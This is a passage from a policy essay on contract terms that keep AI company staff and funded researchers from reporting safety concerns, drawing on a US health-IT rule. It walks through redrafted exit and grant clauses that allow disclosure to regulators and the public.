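Developers may also stop people from sharing what they learn while testing software before its release. Once the software is on sale, developers must let people discuss the six subjects, within the other limits. A similar rule for AI would lift the restriction on Transluce's results about an internal OpenAI model when OpenAI released the model, but would not help if OpenAI never released it.

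The rule would not help the engineer, because it lets developers restrict their own employees and contractors. It would help a hospital that bought an AI diagnostic tool, or a university such as California State if its staff found a flaw in ChatGPT. It would protect them much more than a ban on non-disparagement clauses alone, because it also stops companies from using confidentiality clauses to block reports to regulators.

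Since 30 June 2020 the rule has barred developers from putting the prohibited terms in new contracts, and they must amend older contracts at the next renewal or modification. Until then they must tell customers every year that they won't enforce the old terms. ONC allowed a grace period until April 2021. Companies sent notices, such as NextGen's *Important Communications Condition and Maintenance of Certification Notice* and ModMed's *Communication Condition of Certification Notice*. No study appears to have measured whether doctors then reported more problems or software became safer. Even so, the yearly notices would be worth copying, because people who signed a clause years ago may still believe it binds them.

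### Redrafting an exit agreement

Suppose an AI company gives departing staff this invented clause:

> You will never make any statement that disparages the Company or may harm its reputation. You will keep this agreement secret. If you do not sign, or if you break this promise, the Company may cancel your vested equity.

The most important change is to limit the clause to false statements and confidential data:

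> You will not publish a statement of fact about the Company that you know is false. You will not disclose the Company's trade secrets, personal data about its customers and staff, or security flaws it has not yet fixed.

The engineer can now publish the true sentence about unfinished tests, and Sofia Liguori could object to military contracts without having to show that her objection concerned safety. But the company can no longer stop true but embarrassing remarks or harsh opinions. Competitors may also learn when it planned a release, since a schedule is not usually a trade secret. The promise not to lie adds little to defamation law, so a company could reasonably leave it out. To end a quarrel over a dismissal, the company can pay separately for a promise not to discuss that dismissal.

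Next, the company makes the same promise:

> The Company will not publish a statement of fact about you that it knows is false, and will tell its executives and spokespeople not to do so.

A mutual non-disparagement clause places little burden on an honest company, although the company would have to brief its press office and take responsibility for what the office said. The clause is fair to the departing employee but does little for the public. When OpenAI released former employees from non-disparagement agreements in 2024, it kept the mutual ones in force.

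The clause also needs an end date:

> These promises end two years after you leave, except that you must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret, and personal data permanently.

One of OpenAI's published contract excerpts already limits confidentiality to two years for information other than trade secrets. The drawback is that former staff could eventually describe old strategy meetings and internal arguments, which might embarrass executives or help someone suing the company.

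The carve-outs should be clear to a person without a lawyer:

> If you reasonably believe that something at the Company puts people in serious danger, you may tell a regulator, the police or a legislator everything they need to know, including secrets. You may also warn anyone else, including a journalist, without disclosing trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. You do not need to get our permission or tell us first. You may show this agreement to anyone.

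This gives officials more information than the public, as the health-record rule does. It would cover a safety researcher who thinks her company's tests are legal but too weak. American law mostly doesn't protect her if she takes that concern to a newspaper. The company would lose the chance to correct a mistaken warning before it appeared, and some people would present ordinary grievances as dangers. The safety of its secrets would also depend on the office that received them, and a legislator's staff may not be used to guarding technical files. A company could reduce that risk by naming a secure government channel and asking people to use it for technical evidence.

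Finally, the clause should not affect equity:

> The Company will not cancel, reduce or force the sale of your vested equity, or exclude you from a tender offer, because you did not sign this agreement or because of anything you say.

The term needs to mention tender offers because OpenAI once threatened to exclude people from them. With it in place, the company would have to pay departing employees for their signatures. Offering $40,000 each to 100 people in a year would cost $4 million. The company would also lose a quick remedy against someone who sold secrets to a competitor, and would have to go to court and prove the damage. It could add an exception for people whom a court has found to have stolen trade secrets.

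### Redrafting a grant agreement

The professor who found a flaw a week before a hearing had promised 30 days' notice before any public criticism of the company that funded her. A narrower version might read:

> If research the Company paid for shows a safety flaw in a Company product, the researcher will send the Company the factual claims three days before publishing them. The Company may comment but may not require changes or delay. If waiting could put people in danger, or a public body needs the evidence sooner, the researcher may publish at once and tell the Company at the same time.

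She could now send her claims on 1 March, publish from 4 March and testify on 8 March. Her article about the company's data centres would need no notice. The university could keep its ordinary publication review for patents and the company's confidential information in a separate clause, so the funder would keep its protection for both. But it would have less time to prepare its public response, and three days that included a weekend might be too short to reproduce a complicated result.

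With a shorter notice period, the public could also learn of a flaw before the company had fixed it, so the professor would still need to keep the method private until it was fixed. AI companies already want the urgent-danger exception for themselves. OpenAI's policy, for example, is to report security flaws in other companies' software privately, but it reserves the right to go public without the maker's consent if there is credible evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

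Some universities might still refuse the clause, because the professors' association does not accept advance warning of criticism as a reason for delay. Even three days' notice would give a manager time to call the professor's dean before she testified. A company could reduce that pressure by committing the following year's money before the results came in, or by letting an outside panel decide on renewal. Committing early on her grant would mean promising another $400,000 to a laboratory whose work might disappoint.
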